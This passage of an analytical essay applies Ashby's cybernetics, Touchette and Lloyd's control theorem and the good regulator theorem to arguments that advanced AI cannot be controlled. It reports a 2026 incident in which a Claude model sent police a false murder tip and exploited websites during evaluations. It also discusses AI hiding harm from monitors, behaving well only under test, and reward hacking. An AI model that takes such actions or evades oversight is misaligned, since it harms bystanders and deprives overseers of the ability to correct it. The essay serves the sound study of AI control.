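| All three | 3 bits | 0 bits | 100% |
| First two | 2 bits | 1 bit | 50% |
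| First only | 1 bit | 2 bits | 25% |
| None | 0 bits | 3 bits | 12.5% |

The operator who sees all three lamps picks the repair with the same number as the fault, so the outcome is always 0. The operator who sees only the first lamp knows only whether the fault is from 0 to 3 or from 4 to 7. One of the best strategies is to use repair 0 for the lower half and repair 4 for the upper half. The outcome is then 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, which leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, the minimum the law allows.

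The fault is equally unpredictable in all four rows of the table, yet one operator has perfect control and another has none. A forecast that narrowed the eight faults to the correct four would help the operator without lamps exactly as much as the first lamp would. Prediction is one way to get information about a disturbance, and its advantage is that the information comes early.

Timing can matter more than the number of lamps. If the lamps light ten minutes after a fault and the pump burns out after five, an operator who sees all three lamps is no better off than one who sees none. But one lamp is enough if outcomes 0 to 3 all count as normal running, because the strategy above never produces any other outcome.

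The same applies to an overseer who inspects a program written by an AI before running it. The overseer doesn't have to predict the program, but must be able to tell from the inspection whether it is harmful. This may take some understanding of the program or of the AI that wrote it.

### What a bit of feedback is worth

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much a controller can gain from observing a system. They compare open-loop control, which acts without looking at the system's state, with closed-loop control, which measures the state first and then acts on the measurement. Their theorem is:

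**ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)**

X is the state of the system and C is the state of the controller. ΔH(closed) is the number of bits by which the controller reduces the system's entropy when it uses feedback, and ΔH(open) is the largest reduction it could achieve without measuring the system. I(X;C) is the information it gathers by measuring. Each bit gathered therefore lets the controller reduce the entropy by at most one more bit.

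Their simplest example is a system that is in state 0 or 1. The controller can leave it alone or flip it. If both states are equally likely and the controller can't see the state, neither action reduces the uncertainty. If it can see the state, it flips 1s and leaves 0s, so the system always ends in state 0, and one bit of information has removed one bit of entropy. With a sensor that is wrong 11% of the time, the controller gathers about half a bit of information and removes about half a bit of entropy.

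The reduction achievable "without looking", ΔH(open), is the largest that a blind action could achieve from any starting distribution, not only from the actual one, as Touchette and Lloyd later made explicit in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. A system with four equally likely states shows why this matters. Action A moves states 1 and 2 to state 1 and leaves 3 and 4 where they are. Action B moves 3 and 4 to state 1, 1 to 3, and 2 to 4. Either action, used blindly, reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5.

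A controller that learns whether the state is in the lower or upper pair can choose A for the lower pair and B for the upper, so the system always ends up in state 1. With one bit of information, the controller removes 2 bits of entropy, 1.5 bits more than blind action removed. The theorem still holds, because action A would remove 1 bit from a system equally likely to be in state 1 or 2, and that bit plus the 1 bit of information equals the 2 bits removed. The entropy form of Ashby's law has the same structure when rearranged as H(D) − H(E) ≤ K + I(D;R), where buffering, K, takes the place of ΔH(open).

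Touchette and Lloyd also apply the theorem to chaotic systems, the standard example of unpredictability. They use the logistic map, which produces a series of numbers between 0 and 1. The number after x is r × x × (1 − x). At r = 3.7825 the series jumps around without settling down, and two series that start almost at the same point soon become unrelated. If the uncertainty doubles at each step, an error of one billionth makes a forecast useless after about 30 steps.

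Touchette and Lloyd control the series with a known method that adjusts r slightly whenever x comes close to a target of about 0.7355. In their simulation, the controller ran from step 50 to step 150 and held the series near the target. The erratic jumps returned as soon as it stopped. If uncertainty doubles at each step, the controller needs at least one new bit of information per step to keep up. It doesn't need to forecast 30 steps ahead, because it measures again before the error has had time to grow.

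So a system can be unpredictable in the long run and still controllable. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) extends this approach to turbulent flow and uses it to reduce drag by acting on the flow at a wall.

Touchette and Lloyd's result, which Yampolskiy quotes among his evidence that AI is uncontrollable, specifies how much information a controller needs. In the two-state example, the controller gets that information and succeeds, so the result does not rule out control. To apply it to an AI, one would have to compare how much uncertainty the AI adds to the things people care about with how much its overseers learn in the same time. The overseers might well learn too little if the AI acts thousands of times between their measurements. Like Ashby's law, the theorem covers only entropy, and Touchette and Lloyd point out that control takes more than limiting entropy.

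### Regulators that learn from their own errors

Yampolskiy also quotes a passage from Ashby's 1958 paper about "error-controlled" regulators. Such a regulator receives information about disturbances only through the error, which is the difference between the actual outcome and the desired one. Its task is to keep the error at zero, but the smaller the error, the less information it receives. If it succeeded completely, the error would always be zero and the regulator would receive no information about the disturbances, even though it needs that information to succeed. Ashby calls this absurd and concludes that an error-controlled regulator can never be "100 percent efficient".

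A thermostat is a regulator of this kind, since it responds to the drop in temperature and not to the draught that causes it. It can still control the temperature. The water-bath in Ashby's textbook has to stay between 36 and 37 °C, so a fall from 36.5 to 36.4 °C before the heater comes on doesn't matter.

Whether the thermostat succeeds depends on how fast the error grows. If a draught cools the bath by 0.1 °C a minute from 36.5 °C, the thermostat has five minutes to respond before the temperature leaves the permitted range. With a strong enough heater, checking every minute is enough. If somebody tips in a bucket of ice that cools the water by 1 °C in a few seconds, the same thermostat fails. The time available to detect and correct the error is the permitted error divided by the speed at which the error grows.

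Ashby's argument therefore rules out perfect control by an error-controlled regulator, but not control within limits. It also doesn't apply to regulators that have a source of information besides the error. For example, a thermostat connected to a sensor on the door could turn up the heat before the water started to cool.

An AI company that learns of its models' faults only from accidents is in much the same position as the thermostat. As accidents become rarer, it learns less about the faults that remain, and a year without accidents could mean either that the models are safe or that nothing has triggered their faults yet. One way around this is to provoke errors deliberately where they can do no damage, provided the models behave the same way in tests as they do elsewhere.

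### When surprise becomes dangerous

Correcting errors works only if people survive them. If the essential variable is whether humanity still exists, nobody will be left to correct the first large error. The overseers then have to watch something that changes earlier, as nuclear reactor operators watch the temperature instead of waiting for a meltdown. For this to work, every route to disaster must first produce a warning sign that somebody is watching for.

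Unpredictability matters greatly for control because an AI might take a route that nobody has thought of. In his 2019 paper, Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's term for the extreme case, "strong cognitive uncontainability", in which an AI can win by means that people couldn't have invented and wouldn't understand even if they glimpsed them in advance. One argument for expecting this is that people in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, who had aircraft and radio, and we too may not know everything that is possible. Nobody can rule this out, but it is less likely in chemistry and physics, where known laws exclude a good deal, than in human psychology, which is complicated and often surprising.

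Speed causes a similar problem even when the type of harm is familiar, as with the database that an AI deletes before a stop can take effect. A better forecast would help, and so would a limit such as an hourly cap on a trading program's spending, which works without anyone predicting individual trades. But such limits must be set beforehand, so someone must at least have foreseen the type of harm.

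Harm can also be hidden. If a fault in the pump also switched off the lamps, the operator's responses would carry no information about the fault, however carefully they watched the panel. Mechanical faults rarely do this, and never on purpose, but a capable AI with aims of its own might hide harm deliberately, particularly if it can predict its overseers better than they can predict it. It could behave well when they are likely to check and misbehave when they aren't. Touchette and Lloyd's controller didn't face this difficulty, because the logistic map doesn't adapt to being measured.

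These dangers can combine. If an AI hides a small, reversible harm for long enough, the harm may grow until nobody can reverse it.

### A false tip to the police

A recent case shows how developers can be surprised by an AI system's behaviour and then correct it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several unintended actions that the company's Claude models took on real websites, including running commands on a server through a basic software flaw and getting round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

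In one test, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for sending tips to the police. The model used the form to report that it had seen someone "matching the description" in the area. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the website contained no description of the perpetrator. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to use forms.

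The model sent the tip on 18 July (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and informed the police on 7 October. The police system had flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached the homicide investigators, but the police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

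The surprise came from a gap in Anthropic's instructions, not from superior intelligence, and apparently nobody checked the form before the model sent it. A person who had seen it in time could have recognised the problem at once without having predicted it. The correction, removing live web access, doesn't rely on prediction either. It prevents a model from sending a false tip, breaking into an outside server or doing anything else on the live web that nobody has thought of, although the company also loses the chance to test its models there.

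Anthropic judged that the cases it had found did very little damage. In the Philadelphia case, this was partly because a spam filter that Anthropic didn't control caught the tip. If a detective had acted on it, an innocent person might have come under suspicion weeks before the company knew. Anthropic took ten weeks to notice the mistake, which was tolerable because the tip was in a spam folder. The same monitoring would have given Anthropic no control over an action that did permanent damage within a day.

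## Must humans understand an AI to control it?

An overseer who sees an AI type a false tip into a police website can recognise the problem without having predicted it. If the AI instead changes a few atoms in the design of a new drug, the overseer may see the change and not know whether it is harmful. According to the modelling argument, people would always be in the second position with a superintelligence. On this view, they can't control it because they can't model or explain it, and Ashby showed that a regulator must have a model. Some writers reach the same conclusion without Ashby. Yampolskiy quotes one who says that superintelligences are by definition smarter than us, so we would not understand them and "therefore could not control them".

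### Accurate or comprehensible

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that some decisions of a superintelligence have no explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible, which he calls unexplainability. He also argues that people couldn't completely understand some accurate explanations, which he calls incomprehensibility.

His example is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages by weighing a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that listed all hundred facts and their weights would help nobody. One that gave only the two most important facts would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and the decision might have been different without them.

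This trade-off is real, but how much it matters depends on what someone wants to know. Suppose the network turns down a 62-year-old woman who suspects that her age made the difference. The bank can change her age to 40 in the application and run the network again. If the network still turns her down, being 62 rather than 40 didn't decide the outcome. The bank would need more tests to find out whether the network infers her age from something else, such as the year she opened her first account, but it still wouldn't need the complete explanation.

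Yampolskiy also offers a proof that some decisions have no fully accurate explanation shorter than the model itself. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the whole model and still contain everything relevant to the decision, so he treats explaining as a kind of lossless compression. No method can shorten every string of symbols without loss. For example, there are 1,024 strings of ten 0s and 1s but only 1,023 shorter strings, counting the empty one, so at least two of the long strings would have to share a short one.

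The counting is correct, but it covers all possible strings, most of which look like random noise. Training makes a network pick up regularities, so a trained network is not a random string. The proof also doesn't identify which of the network's decisions are impossible to compress, and they might be ones that nobody needs explained. Yampolskiy advises against an AI that makes only decisions it can explain, because those decisions would not always be the best ones, which could itself be unsafe. This is a real drawback, but people who fear extinction might still accept somewhat worse decisions if they could check them.

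His argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem is much weaker. He matches decisions with statements about whole numbers, and explanations with proofs. Since some true statements have no proof, he concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that the matching need not preserve what the decisions are about. But then one could also match the moves of a tic-tac-toe program with unprovable statements, and he counts such programs as fully explainable.

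Yampolskiy's best argument is a comparison with children. A parent whose five-year-old asks where babies come from gives a very simplified answer or talks about a stork. Yampolskiy thinks the gap between a superintelligence and the smartest adult may be even larger, and it is plausible that no human could understand some explanations. But he goes too far when he concludes that no "non-trivial explanation" can be both accurate and understandable. In one of his own examples, a chess program explains a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. A player who would never have found the sacrifice can follow that explanation, perhaps with a second program to check the alternative moves.

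Still, the people who build AI don't claim to understand it completely. One section of *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is titled "Intellect we don't fully understand". It seems reasonable to grant that nobody will ever have a complete and accurate explanation of a superintelligence, so the modelling argument depends on whether control requires one.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

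Engineers often build a model of a system before they build a regulator for it. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) ask whether this step is optional. They consider a system whose states occur with fixed probabilities, and a regulator that responds to each state. The state and the response together determine the outcome. They call a regulator optimal if no other regulator gives the outcomes lower entropy.

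According to the good regulator theorem, the simplest optimal regulators always give the same response to the same state.

1. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes gives response A and sometimes response B to the same state, and the two lead to different outcomes.
2. Make the regulator choose slightly more often whichever response leads to the more common of the two outcomes. (If they are equally common, either will do.) The common outcome becomes more common and the rare one rarer, so the entropy falls.
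3. That is impossible, because the regulator was already optimal. So if an optimal regulator varies its response to a state, the variation makes no difference to the outcome.
4. Pick one of those responses for each state and always use it. The new regulator is just as good as the old one, and simpler.

Suppose a greenhouse has four equally likely states, and the regulator can only open or close a vent.

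| State of the greenhouse | Vent open | Vent closed |
|---|---|---|
| Cold and dry | Too cold | **Right temperature** |
| Cold and humid | Too cold | **Right temperature** |
| Hot and dry | **Right temperature** | Too hot |
| Hot and humid | **Right temperature** | Too hot |

The best regulator closes the vent when it is cold and opens it when it is hot. The temperature is then always right, so the entropy of the outcomes is zero. In Conant and Ashby's sense, this regulator is a model of the greenhouse. But the model omits humidity. The state of the greenhouse contains 2 bits of information, and somebody who sees only the vent learns 1 bit, whether the greenhouse is hot or cold.

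Nobody has to understand this model either. Some gardeners fit their greenhouse vents with a cylinder of wax, which expands as it warms and pushes the vent open. By the theorem's standard, the cylinder is a model of the greenhouse. A gardener could install it, or discover by trial and error that it works, without knowing why wax expands.

Like the law of requisite variety, the theorem doesn't distinguish good regulation from bad. A vent that opens in the cold and closes in the heat makes the temperature wrong every time. If the gardener records only whether the temperature is right or wrong, the entropy is again zero, so this backward vent is as much a model as the correct one.

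### What counts as a model

The usual criticism, which the mathematician John Baez made in 2016, is that the title claims more than the paper proves. In the abstract, Conant and Ashby say that the regulator must be "isomorphic" with the system, which normally means that the two correspond one to one. Two positions of a vent cannot correspond one to one with four states of a greenhouse. The proof yields only a mapping from states to responses, which can assign the same response to any number of states. In a climate where the vent should always be open, a vent stuck open would therefore count as a model.

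Conant and Ashby find no natural boundary between models and other things. Their examples range from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to subway maps on which only the connections are correct. They remark that an author could seemingly make a claim like their title true "simply by adjusting the definitions", though they believe their own definition picks out a case worth stating. They also say that an optimal regulator need not be a model. If the greenhouse had two identical vents and needed only one open, a gardener who chose between them at random would do as well as one who always opened the left, but Conant and Ashby would call the random gardener unnecessarily complex.

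Later versions of the theorem often omit these qualifications. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* gives Krippendorff's reading, that any regulator that can confine a system's fluctuations must be or have a representation of that system. The theorem itself doesn't apply to a gardener who forgets to close the greenhouse vent on one cold night in ten, because her response isn't a fixed function of the greenhouse's state and she isn't optimal. Yet she still keeps the temperature right most of the time.

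John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proved a stronger version of the theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). The regulator in the original theorem has access to the system's whole state and has only one task, so it never needs to represent anything. Wentworth's regulator receives incomplete evidence about the state and must select what to keep in memory before it receives one of several possible tasks. It then responds using only the task and its memory.

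Different evidence can support different beliefs about the system. If at least one possible task calls for different responses to two sets of beliefs, the regulator must distinguish between them. Wentworth showed that when this is true of every two such sets, the smallest memory that allows the best possible performance is equivalent to a full probability distribution over the system's states, given the evidence. That is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by a model.

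Suppose the greenhouse gardener reads the instruments in the morning and learns only at noon whether the job is to correct the temperature or to prevent mould. The gardener now has to remember the humidity as well as the temperature, which takes 2 bits instead of 1. If the instruments are unreliable and some jobs are worth doing only when the gardener is 90% sure that it is hot, the gardener also has to remember how likely it is to be hot, given the readings.

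The amount of detail a regulator needs in its model depends on the range of tasks it may have to perform. Yampolskiy's full control covers an enormous range of tasks, so it would probably require an extremely detailed model. Overseers who only want to keep a few essential variables within limits can ignore much more, but they should be careful about what they ignore, because a superintelligence may present them with tasks nobody anticipated.

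Even Wentworth's theorem doesn't require a model that anyone can explain. Yampolskiy notes that most people can't explain how they recognise faces, and he takes this as evidence that unexplainability affects every sufficiently complex intelligence. But a doorman who can't explain how he recognises a club's members can still use whatever model he has in his head to keep strangers out.

### What an anaesthetist knows

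"Understanding an AI" can mean knowing how it works inside, knowing which of its behaviours are dangerous, or knowing which response to them works. People often have one of these without the others.

Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s. Researchers have identified many of the molecules in nerve cells that the drugs act on, but they still don't agree on how this makes a patient unconscious. Anaesthetists nevertheless get patients safely through operations every day. They monitor the patient's breathing, oxygen and blood pressure, and they know which changes are dangerous. If blood pressure falls too far, they can reduce the dose, give fluid or inject a drug that narrows the blood vessels. They know a great deal about physiology, but they can do all this without knowing how the anaesthetic causes unconsciousness.

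Conant and Ashby give a similar example of regulation, in which a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The hunter has to adjust for the bird's angle, the wind and the light. Knowing how the pheasant's nervous system works would not improve the shot.

People can also understand a problem without being able to control it. Researchers identified the gene behind Huntington's disease in 1993 and could say exactly what was wrong with it. Doctors could recognise the illness, but for about thirty years afterwards nobody had a treatment that slowed it.

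An overseer can meet the information requirement in the entropy form of the law by recognising dangerous behaviour and matching it with an effective response. The inequality has no term for the AI's internal workings. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a similar idea, which it calls monitorability. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as the degree to which people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other available evidence what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

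However, knowing how something works is one of the best ways to get the other two kinds of knowledge. A chemist who knows how bleach reacts with ammonia can warn people not to mix them before anybody breathes the gas. Without such knowledge, people have to learn from experience, as doctors did with anaesthesia. In 1848 Hannah Greener, a fifteen-year-old English girl, died after inhaling chloroform for an operation on her toenail, and many others died before doctors learned what to watch for. People can't learn from experience about dangers that would kill everybody.

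Experience also helps only if the next case resembles earlier ones. Human bodies are similar enough that what doctors learn from one patient usually applies to the next, but a new AI may differ a lot from its predecessor. An AI might also try to make dangerous behaviour look normal, whereas an anaesthetised patient doesn't try to disguise a dangerous fall in blood pressure.

### When harmful work looks like good work

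The modelling argument is strongest when overseers can't tell harmful behaviour from good behaviour. Suppose half of the programs an AI writes are sound and half contain a hidden fault that will do serious damage. The overseer inspects each program, then approves or rejects it. If the inspection is equally reliable for sound and faulty programs, the overseer's response carries this much information about which kind it is:

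| How often the inspection is right | Information in the response, I(D;R) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 60% | 0.03 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |

An inspection that is right 60% of the time provides only about 3% of the information needed to sort the programs perfectly. At 50%, it provides none, and the only protection left in the law is buffering, which here means rejecting every program.

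Overseers can estimate which row they are in by having someone plant faults in a batch of programs and counting how many the inspection finds. If it finds few, they know not to rely on it, but even finding nearly all of them doesn't show that it would catch a superintelligence's faults, because a superintelligence could probably hide a fault better than the person who planted the test ones.

Asking the AI to explain a program may not help. If the AI can defend a faulty program as convincingly as a sound one, the overseer can't use its explanations to tell which kind it has written, however easy they are to follow. Yampolskiy points out that an advanced AI could tell very believable lies and fit them to the listener's abilities and weaknesses. He also worries that people who get used to accepting answers without an explanation won't notice when the answers become wrong or manipulative. These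 concerns are more troubling than his proofs, which depend on a demand for 100% accuracy, because they also apply to an overseer with much more modest aims.

Knowing how the AI works inside could then matter a great deal. Two programs may look equally good even though the AI was trying to plant a fault in only one of them. If the overseer could reliably detect that difference inside the AI, this would supply the missing bit, even without an understanding of the rest of the AI. Nobody has shown that a superintelligence must contain such a signal, or that it couldn't disguise the signal. But the unexplainability argument doesn't rule out this kind of detection, because it concerns only complete and perfectly accurate explanations.

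The closest overseers now come to understanding an AI may be reading the reasoning that many models write out in ordinary language before they act, which sometimes reveals an intention to misbehave. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, considered monitoring this reasoning promising, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may not last. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that allow monitors to catch misbehaviour are already weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) likewise predicts that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent, though it relies on imperfect proxies. If overseers lose this source of information, they will need another way to tell harmful work from good work, or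 will have to turn down work they can't check.

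## Does the law still apply when humans design the AI?

People build AI systems for their own purposes. If they could build one that pursues their aims, it would belong on the regulator's side of Ashby's table, and its great variety would help them. An overseer who can only check or refuse an AI's work instead treats the AI as a disturbance that people must respond to on their own.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, replies in *Human Compatible* (2019) that we face a different task because people will design the machine themselves. In the passage, which Yampolskiy quotes, Russell grants that if somebody handed us a highly intelligent machine that "might as well have arrived from outer space" and asked us to work out how to control it, we would almost certainly fail. His argument excludes methods that guarantee nobody will understand the result,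 such as copying a human brain into a computer or letting programs evolve.

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, also concede that controlling a much more intelligent system may be nearly impossible if it is trying to escape. However, they add that "as the designers of the system, we get to decide the AGI's goals", where AGI means an AI that surpasses humans in both generality and intelligence. An AI whose only aim is to help people achieve their own goals does not become a threat by becoming more intelligent.

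This reply raises the standard for a proof of impossibility, which now has to cover every possible design. Showing that one particular machine would defeat people's attempts to control it proves only that they can't control that machine. Yudkowsky makes this point in another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, and adds that a single counterexample would refute the claim that no controllable design is possible.

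The same AI can be a regulator in one table and a disturbance in another. A trading program that keeps a pension fund's losses within limits regulates the fund, but its rapid sales may make the market less stable. Whether an AI is a regulator or a disturbance depends on the essential variable and on what the AI does to it, not on its intelligence alone.

### Regulation in two stages

Ashby discusses designed regulators in the last two chapters of his 1956 textbook, where he returns to the water-bath. Suppose one of three things happens each minute: a draught cools the bath, sunshine warms it, or somebody puts a cold object into it. Over 400 minutes there are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 634 bits of variety. Full regulation requires at least as many sequences of responses.

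If each type of disturbance always needs the same response, a machine with a three-line rule can choose every response in place of a person sitting beside the bath. With three responses to choose from, there are only 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 such rules, so picking the right one takes about 4.8 bits. The machine then produces 634 bits of correct responses, and more if the bath runs longer.

Ashby treats design as communication between the maker and the machine. The designer selects one machine from a set of possible machines, which is equivalent to setting a switch permanently. He suggests measuring the amount of design by imagining that the designer gives all the instructions by telephone and counting the bits the line must carry.

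Choosing a machine with the right properties over the many with the wrong ones is itself an act of regulation, so the law of requisite variety also applies to the designer. But it limits only how well the designer can select the machine, which may have a much greater capacity for regulation than its maker. Ashby mentions sociologists who want to regulate society. He doesn't think their human capacities rule out progress, because they can build regulators with greater ones.

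Ashby compares amplifying regulation to using a crane. The driver moves a lever and the crane lifts a locomotive, but almost all the energy comes from coal. In the same way, a designer who amplifies regulation gets most of the selection from another source. Ashby extends the idea to intelligence, which he saw as the power of appropriate selection. He points out that genes already amplify intelligence when they form a brain that does better than they could have specified in detail. Such amplification is consistent with the law of requisite variety, just as cranes are consistent with the conservation of energy.

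### Ten bits and a million decisions

Suppose a hospital group wants an AI to decide which of a million scans need a second look. Half of them do, in no predictable order. The developers have 1,024 candidate designs, and exactly one gets every scan right. Picking that design takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information.

| Stage | Regulator | What the regulator must find out | Information needed | Source of the information |
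|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The developers | Which design is right | 10 bits | Tests and reasoning |
| Operation | The AI | Which scans need a second look | 1,000,000 bits | The scans |

This doesn't break the law. During operation, H(D) is a million bits, and the AI's responses carry a million bits about the scans, so the law allows every outcome to be right. The AI gets this information from the scans, not from the developers. A person making one of these decisions every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need almost a year to finish.

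The developers still need ten bits of information about which design is right. Tossing a coin ten times would also narrow 1,024 designs to one, but with only a 1-in-1,024 chance of choosing the right one. If tests rule out all but four designs, the developers have 8 bits and a one-in-four chance of choosing correctly. They need less information if more designs are acceptable. For example, 5 bits are enough if 32 of the designs are acceptable. If none is acceptable, the developers cannot get an acceptable design by choosing among them.

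Even a search through a huge number of candidates can be quick if each question rules out half of them. Ashby imagines searching the visible universe for one particular atom out of about 10⁷³. Examining the atoms one at a time would be hopeless even for a very fast machine, but somebody who could ask each second which half of the remaining atoms contains it would find it in just over four minutes. A similar search through possible AI designs would be quick if people could answer the corresponding questions, such as which half of the designs contains a safe one, but nobody knows how to answer most of them.

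Tests can also mislead. A design that gets one scan in 10,000 wrong has about a 90% chance of passing a test of 1,000 scans without a mistake. It will make about 100 mistakes in a million decisions, because a machine amplifies bad choices as well as good ones. A hospital might accept 100 unnecessary second looks at scans, but one mistake would be too many if it could kill everybody. If an AI can recognise tests and behave perfectly in all of them whatever its aims, passing them provides no information about those aims.

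The designer's choice must also last. In Ashby's account the designer sets the switch permanently, but Everitt and Hutter describe agents that might change their own reward function through their actions, which amounts to moving the switch. Yampolskiy adds that two perfectly aligned systems may not stay aligned. He argues that if somebody cloned a person, the values of the two copies would begin to diverge as soon as they had different experiences.

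### A suitable response to every situation

Yampolskiy's dilemma already treats the AI as the regulator, so treating it that way doesn't by itself answer the dilemma. He argues that nobody can limit the outputs of an AI with enough variety to be safe.

But an AI can be safe without the freedom to produce every output, as long as it has at least one suitable response to each situation. An output that would do harm in a situation isn't a suitable response to it, so blocking only such outputs removes nothing that safety requires. This is true even if the AI needs infinitely many outputs. Removing all the odd numbers from the whole numbers still leaves infinitely many. Likewise, an AI that creates new knowledge could invent any number of vaccines under a rule never to release a virus.

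A cruder limit can cause the problem that Yampolskiy describes. Consider a self-driving car with three possible responses.

| Situation | Stay in lane | Brake hard | Drive onto the pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road, people on the pavement | Safe | Safe | Harm |
| Child in the road, people on the pavement | Harm | Safe | Harm |
| Brakes failing, traffic ahead, empty pavement | Harm | Harm | Safe |

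A rule that the car must never drive onto the pavement removes the only safe response to the third situation. A rule that forbids this only when people are on the pavement leaves every safe response available. The better rule requires more information about the situation rather than more freedom, because the car has to detect the people.

The cruder rule may still be the right one. Suppose the third situation arises once in ten million trips. Suppose also that, without the rule, the car would mistake a crowded pavement for an empty one and drive onto it once in 100,000 trips. Over ten million trips, the rule would cause one crash and prevent 100.

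Premise 4 of the dilemma is therefore true of some limits. A limit that applies regardless of the situation can forbid an output that is usually harmful but occasionally essential. A filter that can't distinguish harmful outputs from similar harmless ones may block so many that the AI has no suitable response left. And if every available output does some harm, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two dying patients, a strict ban on harm forbids all of them.

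A more recent result in cybernetics, Mick Ashby's ethical regulator theorem (2020), gives the dilemma some support. It lists nine requirements for a regulator that is both effective and ethical. Six, including variety, make it effective, and the other three are ethics, integrity and transparency. In his formula for effectiveness, one factor is variety minus the actions that ethics forbids, so an ethical regulator is at a disadvantage against an unscrupulous rival. This is plausible in a contest, since a company willing to bribe officials has options that an honest competitor lacks.

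But the subtraction counts all forbidden actions equally. If an AI has 1,000 possible actions and ethical rules forbid 100 of them, the formula lowers its effectiveness by 10%, even if none of the 100 would have helped it keep people safe.

### The variety that a goal needs

An AI that avoids harmful outputs needs a standard for what counts as harm. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, apply the law of requisite variety to this standard. Yampolskiy quotes their paper just before he states the dilemma. They want society to write an explicit utility function, a formula that scores how ethically desirable different events are. They imagine an attacker who looks for events that the formula scores wrongly. The attacker's examples are the disturbances, and the formula is the regulator. If people's moral judgements depend on something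 the formula leaves out, the attacker can exploit the omission.

Suppose two patients die of the same illness. One refused treatment, and a doctor deliberately withheld it from the other. A formula based only on outcomes gives both deaths the same score, although most people would judge them very differently. Aliman and Kester therefore want the formula to include the situation beforehand, the action and the result, as a particular person sees them. Each member of society would choose weights for measurable factors, including emotional and cultural ones, and the formula would add up everybody's scores. Society would revise the formula regularly, because moral judgements change.

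Variety here means distinctions between better and worse events. An AI could make very fine distinctions and still have only ten possible actions, so the paper doesn't support Yampolskiy's claim that safety requires unlimited outputs. It does support the separate worry that people will leave something important out of an AI's goals. Aliman and Kester left experiments for future work and acknowledge that an attacker could deceive the AI about what is happening even if the formula were good enough.

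They also suggest reducing the variety of human moral judgements. If AI systems promoted everyone's well-being, people's experiences might become more similar and their judgements might converge. But the AI would then be regulating people's morals, much as the chess partner restricts the queen. An AI could also produce agreement through propaganda, which would count the same under Ashby's inequality.

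How detailed the goal must be depends on what the AI is for. Everitt and Hutter give an example from Yudkowsky, in which one happy experience repeats everywhere until the end of the universe. Most people would find this future repulsive because it lacks variety and growth, but designers could easily forget to exclude it. An AI that shapes the whole future therefore needs a very detailed goal. An AI that designs a bridge and stops when told to needs a much less detailed one, so it is more plausible that people have only a limited amount to tell it.

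Everitt and Hutter also cite Goodhart's law, which says roughly that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An AI rewarded for good work might short-circuit the reward signal. It would then regulate the wrong variable very well, like a thermostat that keeps its own sensor at 36.5 °C while the bath goes cold, and more variety would only make it better at this.

They define misalignment as the average gap between the AI's scores and its designers' scores, taken over the histories that the AI's own behaviour produces. A related danger is that the AI's behaviour can increase this gap even if nobody changes either set of scores. Suppose the scores agree in 99 kinds of situation and differ by one point in the hundredth. If all 100 are equally common, the average gap is 0.01. If the AI steers towards the hundredth whenever it can, the average gap approaches 1.

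### Rice's theorem and the 91% estimate

Yampolskiy accepts that Russell is right in theory. But he replies that in practice the first general AI will probably be much like the machine from outer space, and that Rice's theorem implies we couldn't test such a machine for safety.

Rice's theorem is a result in computer science from 1953. It says that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For the property of doing harm, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

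1. Suppose a perfect tester can tell whether any given program will ever do harm.
2. Take any harmless calculation and add an instruction to do something harmful when it finishes.
3. The new program does harm only if the calculation finishes, so the tester can find out whether any calculation will ever finish.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every calculation. The perfect tester therefore cannot exist.

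Yampolskiy quotes a similar proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no program can solve the problem of containing a superintelligence. It too rules out only a method that works for arbitrary programs. People could build a tester that sometimes returns "don't know" and refuse to run anything it doesn't approve. They can also write programs simple enough to check, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe. Rice's theorem doesn't establish that a cautious tester would reject every AI capable enough to be useful, though it might.

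Yampolskiy estimates how likely we are to face an arbitrary AI from attendance at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The main event attracts more than 10,000 people, and a safety workshop there may attract up to 100. He infers about a 1% chance that safety-minded researchers will create an early general AI. He then assumes, generously, that they are ten times as productive as everyone else, so the 100 count as 1,000 against roughly 10,000 others. This raises their share to 1,000/11,000, or about 9%, and leaves a 91% probability that we will have to deal with an arbitrary AI.

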